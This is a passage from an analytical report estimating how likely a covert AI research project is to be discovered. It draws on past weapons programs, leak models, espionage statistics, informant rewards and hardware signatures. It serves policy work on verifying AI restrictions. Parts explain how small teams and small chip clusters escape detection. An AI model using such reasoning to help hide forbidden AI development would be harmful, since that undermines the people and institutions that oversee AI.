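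There is much less data on small teams. South Korea's weapon designers, India's device team and Aum Shinrikyo each ran for about two years before succeeding or being found. The laser experiments add seven years, the chemical enrichment two, and the plutonium work about one. In total, there were two confirmations in sixteen years, or 0.125 a year, almost the same rate as for the whole table. But the 95% interval runs from 0.015 to 0.45, so the chance of confirmation within three years could be anywhere from 4% to 74%. Neither confirmation is a good model for finding a quiet team, because one followed a mass poisoning and the other a government's attempts to buy nuclear plants from France, Canada and Belgium. Excluding those two cases leaves no confirmations in twelve years, which would happen 5% of the time even if the true rate were 0.25 a year.

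### How good the agencies' estimates were

A high rate of first suspicion is less impressive if agencies also suspect many countries that have no program. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied US misestimates of foreign nuclear programs in a 2014 article. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, earlier research on US forecasts found a general trend of overestimation, with occasional underestimates. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports that Montgomery saw the absence of weapons in Iraq as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats.

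Alex Bollfrass, who compared US, British and German assessments from the Cold War, disagrees. Writing for Good Authority, he calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. He calls the estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war a major exception.

Bollfrass's 90% is the share of estimates that were correct, not the probability that US intelligence would detect a covert program. The correct estimates include accurate reports that a country still has no bomb. Because most countries are not running a covert program in most years, an agency could be right over 90% of the time and still miss half of the programs.

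Most of the research is also about how well agencies judged the progress of programs they already knew existed. US agencies knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb, but according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, they thought 1953 was the most probable date for the first one. The Soviet Union tested it in 1949. Bollfrass's finding that agencies were less accurate about larger and more complex programs is also about this kind of judgment, since a large program gives an agency more to misjudge without being harder to notice.

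His more useful finding for a base rate is that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence assessments, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. He also found that agencies did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, although intelligence about A.Q. Khan's supply network exposed Libya's program. The South Korean confession fits the inspection finding, since the laboratory came forward when it was about to face more intrusive inspections. Most of the nuclear cases in the table occurred when there was some international inspection. If small AI projects faced no comparable inspectors, this difference would make the historical rate too high for them.

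### Programs that nobody found

The table includes only programs that eventually became public, so it omits any that stayed secret. Each omitted program would add years at risk and no detections, so the true detection rate is lower than the table suggests. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins counts nine states known or suspected to have done clandestine nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that count alone doesn't show how many others did so without arousing suspicion.

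Researchers can estimate how many covert programs existed by comparing lists from two intelligence services. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose one service has found eight programs and another has found six, with four in common. Together they know of 8 + 6 − 4 = 10. The second service found four of the first service's eight, so it seems to find about half of all programs. If its six programs are half of the total, there are twelve, and two remain unfound. In general, with n₁ and n₂ programs on the lists and m on both, the estimate is

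N = n₁n₂/m = (8 × 6)/4 = 12.

The lists are so short that chance alone makes the estimate rough. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers gives a total of 11.6 programs, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the ten known programs to about fifteen.

The more serious problem is that the method assumes the services find programs independently. Suppose that two of the four shared programs are on the second list only because the first service passed on a tip. The second service then found four programs by itself, two of which were also on the first list. The estimated total becomes (8 × 4)/2 = 16, which leaves an estimated six programs unfound instead of two. Sharing information increases the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate of unfound programs too low.

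The estimate can be too low even if the services never talk to each other. Suppose there are 24 programs, 8 careless and 16 careful. The first service finds 75% of the careless ones and 12.5% of the careful ones, for an expected total of 6 + 2 = 8. The second finds 62.5% and 6.25%, for an expected total of 5 + 1 = 6. The expected overlap is 3.75 careless programs and 0.125 careful ones, or about 4. These are the same lists as before, so the formula again gives about 12. But there are 24 programs, and both services miss about 14 of them, nearly all careful.

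Any programs hidden so well that neither service could ever find them don't affect either list, so the formula can't count them. The formula can also give too many programs if the services look in different places. For example, if one watches Asia and the other watches Africa, their lists will hardly overlap. But intelligence services mostly look for the same kinds of mistakes with the same kinds of sources, so the estimate is better read as a minimum.

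The two versions of the example give a rough correction to the base rate. The table has thirteen programs, each at risk for about five years on average. If there are two undiscovered programs for every ten known ones, the table is missing about 2.6 programs and 13 years at risk. Including them lowers the rate of confirmation from 0.13 to 9/82, or 0.11 a year, and the chance of confirmation within three years from 32% to 28%. If there are 14 undiscovered programs for every ten known ones, the table is missing about 18 programs and 91 years. The rate is then 9/160, or 0.056 a year, and the three-year chance is 16%. The ratios are invented, so the corrected rates only show how strongly the answer depends on the number of undiscovered programs.

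The true rate might be higher, because intelligence services keep their successes secret, partly to protect their sources. A service might have known about the laser experiments in 1995 and told no one, in which case the table wrongly treats them as censored. The rumors about South Korea's plutonium give some reason to think this happens. Secret successes probably matter less than the missing programs, because each one can only correct a case already in the table or add one to it, while the number of programs that nobody has found has no such limit.

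The South Korean disclosures are some evidence that many covert programs went undetected, at least at laboratory scale. When South Korea had to disclose its nuclear work, four undeclared activities came to light within a year, the oldest dating from 1979. However, one country is a poor sample, and South Korea had an unusually large nuclear industry and a history of interest in nuclear weapons.

### Small centrifuge plants

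A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas very fast. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that almost any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He also thinks a secret program would be enormously difficult to detect. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp about the study, he and his colleagues examined the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries.

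*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) includes a passage from the study on how much smaller an enrichment effort could be than it once was. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

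A small centrifuge plant gives off very little that a distant sensor could pick up. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, modeled the radio emissions from the motors of 1,000 centrifuges. He found that they should be detectable from 0.5 to 3 kilometers away if nobody shields the building, so an agency would need to know roughly where the plant was before it could use this signal. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking instead for the plant that makes the uranium hexafluoride centrifuges need, because it may release particles that air samplers could collect.

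Kemp's history is of limited use for the base rate because it doesn't give the number of countries that tried to hide their centrifuges or how long they succeeded. It shows that many countries could build centrifuges, and Jenkins adds that thirteen of the twenty states with enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Some of the countries, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Kemp's argument about detection rests mainly on what a centrifuge plant emits, but most of the programs in the table were discovered in other ways. Informants, defectors, exiles and spies exposed more of them than any sensor did. The low emissions of small plants are therefore strong evidence that satellites and air samplers will often fail, but much weaker evidence that intelligence services as a whole will.

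### Iran's unlocated sites

When Fordow became public in 2009, FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* pointed out that the plant was far too small to supply power stations and too small to be of much use to a weapons program by itself. A plausible explanation was that Iran had planned several covert plants and Fordow was the only one anyone had found. Iran told inspectors that it had no others under construction or in operation. A few days after the analysis appeared, Iran announced plans for ten more. By 2010, intelligence agencies and inspectors suspected that it was preparing to build some of them, according to FAS's *The Revelation of Fordow+10*.

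In June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant but gave no details. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, quotes a November 2025 report in which the IAEA still did not know the plant's precise location, whether it held nuclear material, or whether the attacks had hit it. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso think the plant was inside a tunnel complex at Esfahan, and CSIS also considers those tunnels the likely site.

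At other sites the agency has the reverse problem of knowing that a facility exists but not what it is for. Albright and colleagues describe a tunnel complex near Natanz that Iran built in 2007 and has never explained. It seemed dormant for more than a decade, and Iran began reactivating it about five years before the war. Iran is also building a larger complex next to it, under Pickaxe Mountain, which it announced in 2020 as a hall for assembling centrifuges. CSIS compared satellite images from June and September 2025 and saw a new security wall and extended tunnel entrances. It concluded that Iran might be building the announced hall, adding work on uranium metal, or preparing a secret enrichment plant, and that it could not tell which from images alone. An analyst who adds these tunnels to a table of covert programs has to decide whether a site counts as found when outsiders can see it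 but cannot establish its purpose.

How long a secret site has to operate matters as much as its size. Iran Watch assumes that a covert activity carries some risk of discovery every day (the detection rate λ), for example from an insider turning informant, and that conspicuous activities are noticed sooner. It estimates that a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges could turn uranium already enriched to 60% into fuel for five weapons in about 15 days. Starting from natural uranium, a plant with 1,044 centrifuges would need 1,535 days. At the table's uncorrected rate of 0.13 a year, the chance of confirmation is about 0.5% in the first case and 42% in the second. Neither figure includes the risk of discovery while the plant is built and the centrifuges are installed, which could be most of the risk in the shorter case.

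The historical rate may be much too low for Iran, though. The strikes killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, according to an Israeli ambassador whom CSIS cites, and both CSIS and Iran Watch take the precision of the attacks as evidence that Israeli intelligence had penetrated the program deeply. Iran Watch thinks this could make it risky for Iran to hide centrifuges or restart the program at secret sites, even small ones that would be hard to spot from above. But Israel had spent many years and much effort on one country whose nuclear ambitions it already knew about. A service looking for an unknown team in an unknown country would start without that knowledge or earlier work.

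## Team size, duration and leaks

Any member of a secret project might talk. In the simplest model, each member independently has the same small probability p of exposing the project in a given year, so a team of n people stays undetected for the year with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, the detection rate is close to np, so doubling the staff doubles the rate.

Grimes (2016) tried to measure p in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would involve too many people to stay secret. His estimate is a poor guide to a small AI project, although it is the obvious starting point.

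### Grimes's model

Grimes writes the chance that a leak exposes a secret within t years as

L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and N is the number of people who know. This is the earlier formula for detection at a constant rate, with φ in place of λ. He assumes that a single leak is enough and that it comes from inside, either on purpose or by accident. Outside investigators play no part.

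He took p from three American affairs. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's laboratory was producing unsound forensic evidence. Grimes supposed that by the time each secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives

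p = 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N)

| Affair | People counted | Years | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

All three values of p follow from the formula. Grimes chose large headcounts because they make p smaller, which favours the conspirators. He then used the smallest value, about four in a million.

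At that rate, the chance of exposure stays below 5% for 5 years only if at most 2,521 people know the secret. (His table lists 2,531, but his formula gives 2,521, which matches his text.) The limit is 1,257 people for 10 years, 502 for 25 years and 125 for 100 years.

For the example project, with 20 people and three years, the formula gives a 0.025% chance of exposure, or one in 4,000. The philosopher Ryan Ross noticed that the model gives small groups a very low chance of exposure. He calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that 100 people would have a 4% chance of exposure in a century and would reach 95% only after about 7,327 years. Twenty people would take about 36,600 years to reach 95%.

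The original paper also contained a mathematical error, which Grimes fixed five weeks later in *Correction* (2016). When the number of conspirators changes over time, the rate has to be added up year by year, but he had multiplied the elapsed time by the final rate. In one of his examples, 5,000 people share a secret, p is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and half of the remaining group disappears every ten years. The original formula gave a probability of exposure that peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The corrected formula gives about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%. For a single event whose participants gradually die, the correction raised the largest group size that keeps the risk below 5% over ten years from about 650 to 1,328. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

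Even after the correction, the formula's answer for a large group depends on whether time is counted in years or weeks. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so even a million conspirators can't be exposed faster than once per unit of time, on average. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counts in weeks and finds that a plot among 886,640 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. With the same p expressed per year, the formula gives about 160 weeks. For 20 people, the two versions agree almost exactly.

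### Who counts as being in on it

The choice of cases matters much more than the mathematics. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out. As with the weapons programs, leaving out secrets that nobody exposed makes the estimated rate too high. He also doubts that the three cases should be grouped together. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals. Snowden took enormous personal risks and prepared his disclosure meticulously, so his case is weak evidence of how an ordinary employee would behave.

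The headcounts bias p in the other direction. Martin Robbins, a science journalist, objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017) that the NSA figure covers the entire workforce, including janitors, when hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved. With 300 people instead of 30,000, p for PRISM becomes 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the example project's chance of exposure rises from 0.025% to 2.4%. With 30 people, that chance is 21%. For the FBI case, Grimes similarly counted 500 laboratory staff, though he mentions that only 28 agents did the discredited hair analysis. Using 28 gives p = 0.0044 and a 22% chance of exposure for the example project.

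An analyst can't calculate how far the two biases offset each other. Grimes thinks his estimate is still too low for most conspiracies. The recounts above support him, but they depend on guesses about who knew what. Robbins adds that the sample has no groups of 10 or 20 people, the size that matters here.

Another philosopher, M Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, objects that none of the three men who exposed these affairs was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for example, uncovered fraud in which he had taken no part. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that all three were still insiders, since they learned what they knew by working for the institutions involved. For an AI project, n should therefore include people close enough to notice something, such as the institute's accountant or a system administrator. For a project with 20 researchers, n might be 30 or 40.

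A leak also doesn't always lead to public exposure. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. People questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. An intelligence service might need much less than a public scandal, since one credible remark from a team member could be enough to start an investigation if somebody recognises its importance. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, worries that a case officer who hasn't been asked to look for AI information may hear something valuable and never report it, because much of it is in unfamiliar jargon. He wants every case officer to have basic training in AI.

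### Spies per cleared person

American espionage cases offer another way to estimate how often people betray secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 offenders from a database kept by PERSEREC, the Pentagon's personnel security research center. Of these, 67 began after 1989, or about 2.6 a year over 26 years.

To turn this into a rate, an analyst needs the number of people with access to secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives 4,917,751 holders of US security clearances in October 2012, and Inside Defense reports 4.2 million for fiscal 2015. Dividing the yearly number of offenders by these totals gives one offender a year for every 1.6 to 1.9 million cleared people, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per person. For comparison, the Cato Institute (2021) puts the annual rate of identified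 espionage in the general population at one in 13.1 million for people born in the United States and one in 2.2 million for those born abroad.

The rate per cleared person is a rough estimate. Some of Herbig's 67 offenders had no clearance, and a quarter were intercepted before they could pass anything on, so the rate of successful betrayal by cleared people is lower. But her data include only identified spies, and others may be missing because spies can go undetected for years. John Walker, a Navy radioman, spied for 20 years before his arrest in 1985. Most cleared people also know little that a foreign service would badly want, whereas everyone on a small AI project would know its main secret.

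The weapons programs give a much higher figure. Their small teams had a confirmation rate of 0.125 a year, or about 0.0042 per person per year if a typical team had 30 people.

| Basis of the rate | Per person per year | 20 people over three years |
|---|---|---|
| US espionage cases per cleared person | 0.0000006 | 0.003% |
| Grimes's lowest rate | 0.000004 | 0.025% |
| Grimes's highest rate | 0.000245 | 1.5% |
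| Small weapons teams | 0.0042 | 22% |

The weapons rate is about a thousand times Grimes's preferred rate. Much of the gap probably comes from his headcounts, since counting only the 28 hair analysts gives nearly the same rate as for the weapons teams. The two rates also measure different things. Foreign governments were looking for weapons programs, and the programs did things that outsiders could see. South Korea tried to buy nuclear plants abroad, and Aum Shinrikyo attacked people with sarin. Dividing the detection rate by the number of staff attributes these discoveries to the staff, even though neither required anyone on the team to talk.

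The larger programs in the historical table had seven confirmations in 56 years, or 0.125 a year. That is about the same rate per program as for the small ones, although the larger programs usually employed many more people, so their rate per person was far lower. If leaks by individual members had caused most detections, the larger programs should have had a higher rate per program.

### The scaling exponent

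A more general formula lets an analyst choose how strongly detection depends on team size:

λ(n) = λ₀(n/n₀)^α

Here λ₀ is the detection rate for a reference team of n₀ people, and α is the scaling exponent. The rate is proportional to team size if α is 1, as in Grimes's model for small groups, and doesn't depend on team size if α is 0. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the team doubles the rate. The exponent matters most when an analyst extrapolates between teams of very different sizes. Going from a program of 1,000 people to a team of 20 divides the rate by 50 if α is 1 and by about 7 if α is 0.5, but leaves it unchanged if α is 0.

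The best argument for an exponent of 1 is that betrayal is usually an individual decision. Of Herbig's 67 recent offenders, 60% volunteered and about another 16% were recruited through family or friends. Heuer, writing earlier for the Defense Department's security researchers, also found that about 75% of cleared Americans arrested for espionage had volunteered or been recruited by a close friend who had volunteered. He explains that foreign services find it hard to locate a willing seller without being caught. If services mostly wait for volunteers, each additional employee is one more potential volunteer. The exponent could be above 1 where exposure depends on contacts between members, since doubling a team from 20 to 40 people raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780.

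One reason α might be lower is that many employees in a large organisation don't know what the work is for. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how officials divided up plans so that any one leak would reveal little. If the number of people who understand the purpose grows only as the square root of the staff, then α is 0.5 for leaks that depend on understanding it. A team of 16 would have 4 such people, and a team of 400 would have 20.

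Members of a team also tend to know the same outsiders, so the twentieth member adds fewer new people who might notice something than the first did. Leaks can cluster too. If one member volunteers information to a foreign intelligence service and then recruits two friends on the project, the service has three sources but has discovered the project only once.

The effect of selecting loyal staff is harder to judge. A large state program can hire investigators to vet its employees, which lowers the risk per person. A small group starts with the people its founders trust most, but as it grows it has to take people they know less well, which raises the risk per person. Careful selection therefore lowers p for both kinds of project without clearly lowering α.

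An exponent near 0 makes sense if the service starts with a list of experts. Suppose it keeps files on one in five of the people who could do the research. A team of 20 drawn at random from that whole pool has a 99% chance of including somebody with a file, so doubling the team would barely raise that chance. If that person stops publishing and moves to an institute with no obvious purpose, the service has a reason to look, whatever the team's size. A team of three has only a 49% chance of including somebody on the list, so size would matter more. A team of talented newcomers might include nobody on the list. Even if the service recognises a name and notices an anomaly, it still has to investigate.

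Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. A simple way to combine them is to give every project a fixed rate b, from watched experts, purchases and interest in the country, plus a rate a for each member:

λ(n) = b + an

For small changes in team size, the exponent is then an/(b + an), the members' share of the total. With b = 0.05 a year and a = 0.0025, each source contributes 0.05 for a team of 20, so the exponent is 0.5. It is 0.09 for 2 people and 0.91 for 200. An exponent measured on large programs would therefore be too high for small teams, and extrapolating with it would make small teams look harder to find than they are.

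The weapons programs are the only data for a direct test, and they suggest a low exponent. If the larger programs had about 1,000 people each and the exponent α were 1, the small teams would be expected to have 0.06 confirmations in their sixteen years at risk, but they had two. Two or more confirmations would occur about 0.2% of the time with an exponent of 1, and 5% of the time with 0.5. However, leaving out South Korea and Aum Shinrikyo, as before, removes both confirmations. The remaining record is compatible with any exponent from 0 to 1, so an analyst has to use that whole range in the estimate.

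### Time, turnover and former members

In Grimes's model, a small group's chance of exposure depends only on its total person-years. Twenty people working for three years have the same chance of exposure as sixty people working for one year, because both total 60 person-years. If α, the exponent on team size, is below 1, duration matters more than team size. With α at 0.5, the three-year project accumulates about 1.7 times as much risk as the one-year project. An analyst who knows only the total person-years can't convert them into a probability without choosing a value for α.

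Turnover also raises the risk of a leak, especially in a long project, because people who leave still know the secret. If three of the 20 members leave each year and the project replaces them, 29 people know after three years. Current and former members together have then known the secret for 73.5 person-years, compared with 60 without turnover. After ten years, the totals are 350 and 200. Former members may also be more likely to talk, since they no longer have colleagues or security officers around them, and some leave angry. (Disgruntlement was nearly tied for the third most common motive among Herbig's recent offenders.) If former members talk at twice the rate of current members, the risk is equivalent to that from 87 person-years of current membership after three years and 500 after ten.

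Grimes also considered groups that remove their own members. He argued that this would frighten the others and raise the chance that each of them talks. If that chance rises as fast as the group shrinks, the overall leak rate stays the same.

Recruitment also reveals a project to people who don't join it. Dai and Handley-Schachler, whom Hagen cites on accounting fraud, note that a person who was asked to join a conspiracy may report it. If half of the people approached say no, filling 20 posts leaves 20 outsiders who have heard at least part of the plan. Some of the people approached may work for the intelligence services trying to detect the project. Scher's list of measures against covert AI projects includes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters or as customers looking to buy or rent chips. Such operations would raise the detection rate mainly at the start, when investigators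 still have plenty of time to act on what they find.

After that, the rate may fall, because the project has finished most of its hiring, the members have settled on explanations for their friends, and the least discreet of them may already have given it away. Robbins doubts that p stays constant in any real conspiracy, partly because some secrets become less important to hide as the years pass. In an AI project, the rate may rise instead. Mulligan says that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, and that to some of them competition between countries looks trivial next to the risk AI poses to humanity. A researcher who could ignore that risk while nothing worked might find it harder to ignore once the system began to succeed. The rise would then come near the end of the project, when detection is least useful.

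### AI agents in place of staff

AI systems could reduce n. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner published an account of porting Bun, the software he created for running JavaScript, in which AI agents did the work and one engineer supervised them. This is evidence that agents can replace a programming team on some large jobs. Research is harder because a new kind of AI has no existing program to match, as a port does.

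If agents took over most of the research, a foreign service would lose many of its possible sources. Agents have no relatives or former colleagues, and a case officer can't meet one at a conference. Scher points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they are small enough for consumer hardware. How much this reduces detection depends on α. If leaks by members are the only route, going from 20 people to 5 cuts the detection rate to a quarter. The cut does little if the service is watching the project's best-known scientist, who is probably one of the five.

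A project that rents its agents from a commercial provider leaves records with that company. These may include the instructions, the code and the payment details, which together could show what the project is for. Satellite images and chip sales can't show this. Scher's list of verification measures includes monitoring what AI models are asked to do on declared chips, to find forbidden research. He notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people.

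Fairly weak monitoring would be enough to replace the lost human sources. At the weapons teams' rate of 0.0042 per person per year, cutting 15 people lowers the detection rate by about 0.06 a year. A provider with a 6% chance each year of noticing the project and telling the right authority would offset this reduction. That requires somebody to review the provider's records and the law to allow the company to share them. A project that runs models on its own computers leaves no such records, but it needs enough hardware to run them.

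### Paying people to talk

Governments can also try to raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program that Scher takes as a model would pay an informant $1–3 million on a $10 million sanction. It also protects informants' anonymity and forbids employers from retaliating.

These features don't transfer easily to a covert project abroad. The SEC can pay rewards from the fines it collects from companies, but nobody can collect a fine from a secret government laboratory, so the parties to an agreement would have to fund fixed rewards themselves. An employer's promise not to retaliate also gives little protection to someone whose own government runs the project, so asylum may matter more than money. Members of an illegal project might also fear prosecution if they come forward. Scher expects that penalties for forbidden research could include prison, and Ross lists prison among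 the reasons conspirators have to stay quiet. Without some form of immunity, a strict ban could deter people from joining but also deter those who do join from reporting the project.

Money probably matters less than the size of the SEC's payments suggests. It was a motive for only 28% of the recent offenders in Herbig's study, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s, and 68% of the recent group received no payment. If a reward tripled the number of leaks by people who care about money and had no effect on anyone else, total leaks would rise by 56%. That increase would be useful, but it would not turn a very low detection rate into a high one. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because people who sell secrets to foreign governments may differ from people who report a danger to an inspectorate.

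Project leaders would react too, because knowing that any member could become rich by talking gives them a reason to hire fewer people. With an exponent of 1, making the team 36% smaller would cancel the 56% gain, although the project would probably take longer.

Scher also suggests that political leaders should openly tell their officials that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. He cites a 1973 directive in which CIA Director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order requires almost no resources and could help expose a project that part of a government is hiding from the rest, but it would do little to expose one that the leaders had approved.

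Large rewards would also attract false reports. Mulligan expects language models to help people who have no real access invent convincing stories and sustain them over time, so a service that pays for tips would need enough experts to check them.

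## Computing hardware as evidence

Chips can reveal a project because someone has to buy, deliver and power them. This evidence exists even if everyone involved stays loyal, but a project with fewer chips leaves less of it.

### Power, space and cost

A site needs more power per chip than the 700 watts the chip itself draws. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that xAI's Colossus, the largest known cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, needed 300 MW and cost $7 billion, or 1.5 kilowatts and $35,000 per chip. The table applies these figures to smaller clusters and assumes the common arrangement of eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack.

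| H100s | Power | US homes with the same demand | Space | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120–150 MW | About 120,000 | About 3,100 racks | $3.5 billion |
| 1,000 | 1.2–1.5 MW | About 1,200 | About 30 racks | $35 million |
| 300 | 360–450 kW | About 350 | About 10 racks | $10.5 million |
| 8 | 10–12 kW | About 10 | One server | $280,000 |

At 100,000 chips, every source of information works, including satellite images, electricity records and the chip maker's sales records.

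Satellites and electricity records are of little use for finding a cluster as small as 1,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, any of which could hold such a cluster in a small part of its space, and more than 80% of the electricity that data centers use goes to work other than AI. They think even 5,000 chips would be too small a load to find this way. Special cooling equipment might distinguish an AI site, but they doubt it would do so reliably. Trade and financial records are still useful for finding a 1,000-chip cluster, because few customers spend $35 million on AI chips.

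An eight-chip server costs about as much as other equipment a university department might buy. The seller has a record of the sale, but it looks like many others. The remaining evidence of a small project is mostly what people say, write and publish.

The power needed for a given amount of computing also falls over time. Pilz and colleagues find that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers improves by a factor of 1.34 each year, and Scher and Thiergart cite a factor of 1.6 for chips. After five years at these rates, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would need only 0.1 to 0.35 MW.

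### What eight H100s are enough for

How much an agency loses at the bottom of the table depends on what a team can do with one server. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 techniques behind two leading open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, he estimated from the original paper how much computation the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the techniques would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

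The most famous example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The training runs in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish in three and a half hours.

About half of the techniques also fit under a limit of roughly 10²¹ FLOP, the amount of computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. Eight H100s could do that much in less than four days. Barnett warns that publications leave out failed attempts, so researchers used more computation than he could count. But even if they used ten times as much, eight H100s could do the work in just over a month.

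Barnett didn't measure how much each technique helped, so half of the techniques may not account for half of the progress. The speed of the hardware used to develop a new technique has also more than doubled each year. If that trend continues, the median technique in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight H100s would take ten years to do that much computation. However, the trend partly reflects how many chips researchers had, and Barnett expects that people with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and look for different ideas.

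Scher relies on Barnett's result when he calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable. He means that he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them, and he leaves a full analysis to others. A service that found one in five such clusters would not meet that standard, but it would still have a 20% chance of finding any particular project. His judgment also covers only the detection of hardware, and a team member can report an eight-chip project as easily as a large one.

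Even finding the server might not reveal much about the project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Owning eight H100s without registering them would be legal, so an inspector who found them would still have to find out what they were running. *Is a pause enforceable*, which announces a paper on verification, suggests that every policy may have a cluster size below which governments can't enforce it.

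### Testing ideas at scale

A technique that works on eight chips may not work on 100,000. Scher cites people in the industry who say many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. If every good idea needs a large test, a small project has to become more visible before it can succeed.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of different sizes with and without various techniques, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the techniques helped about equally at every size tested, and these together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The Transformer, however, saved more computation over the older LSTM design as the models grew. The research institute Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives this saving as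 6.3 times for 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times for 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the amounts of computation used in 2023, where the Transformer and a better way of dividing computation between model size and training data account for 88% of the savings they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues find a gain of less than 100 times for small amounts of computation. The extrapolation is the weak point, and Epoch AI criticises it for extending results from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 100,000.

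The Transformer appears in both studies. Its inventors needed less than one H100, but most of its value appeared only when others used it with far more computation. A small team could therefore make a major discovery and be unable to benefit from it, or even to know how important it was. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop as well as to validate. Part of the disagreement may be about where development ends. Barnett counts the computation used for the first paper, and he notes that the large tests often came in later papers.

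*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this dependence as C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computation used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the team gets more chips. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they kept getting more chips. A team that expected to have 300 chips for years would look for methods that work well on 300, and if Byrnes is right about brain-like algorithms, it would never need to run a large test.

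The need for testing also affects when evidence appears. Suppose purchases and deliveries expose a 300-chip cluster at a rate of 0.06 a year and never expose an eight-chip cluster. A three-year project with all 300 chips from the start has a 16% chance of exposure through its hardware. If it works on eight chips for two years and gets the rest in the third, the chance is 6%, all of it in the final year. A government that needs a year to respond would then get no useful warning from hardware.

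### How much hardware outsiders have found

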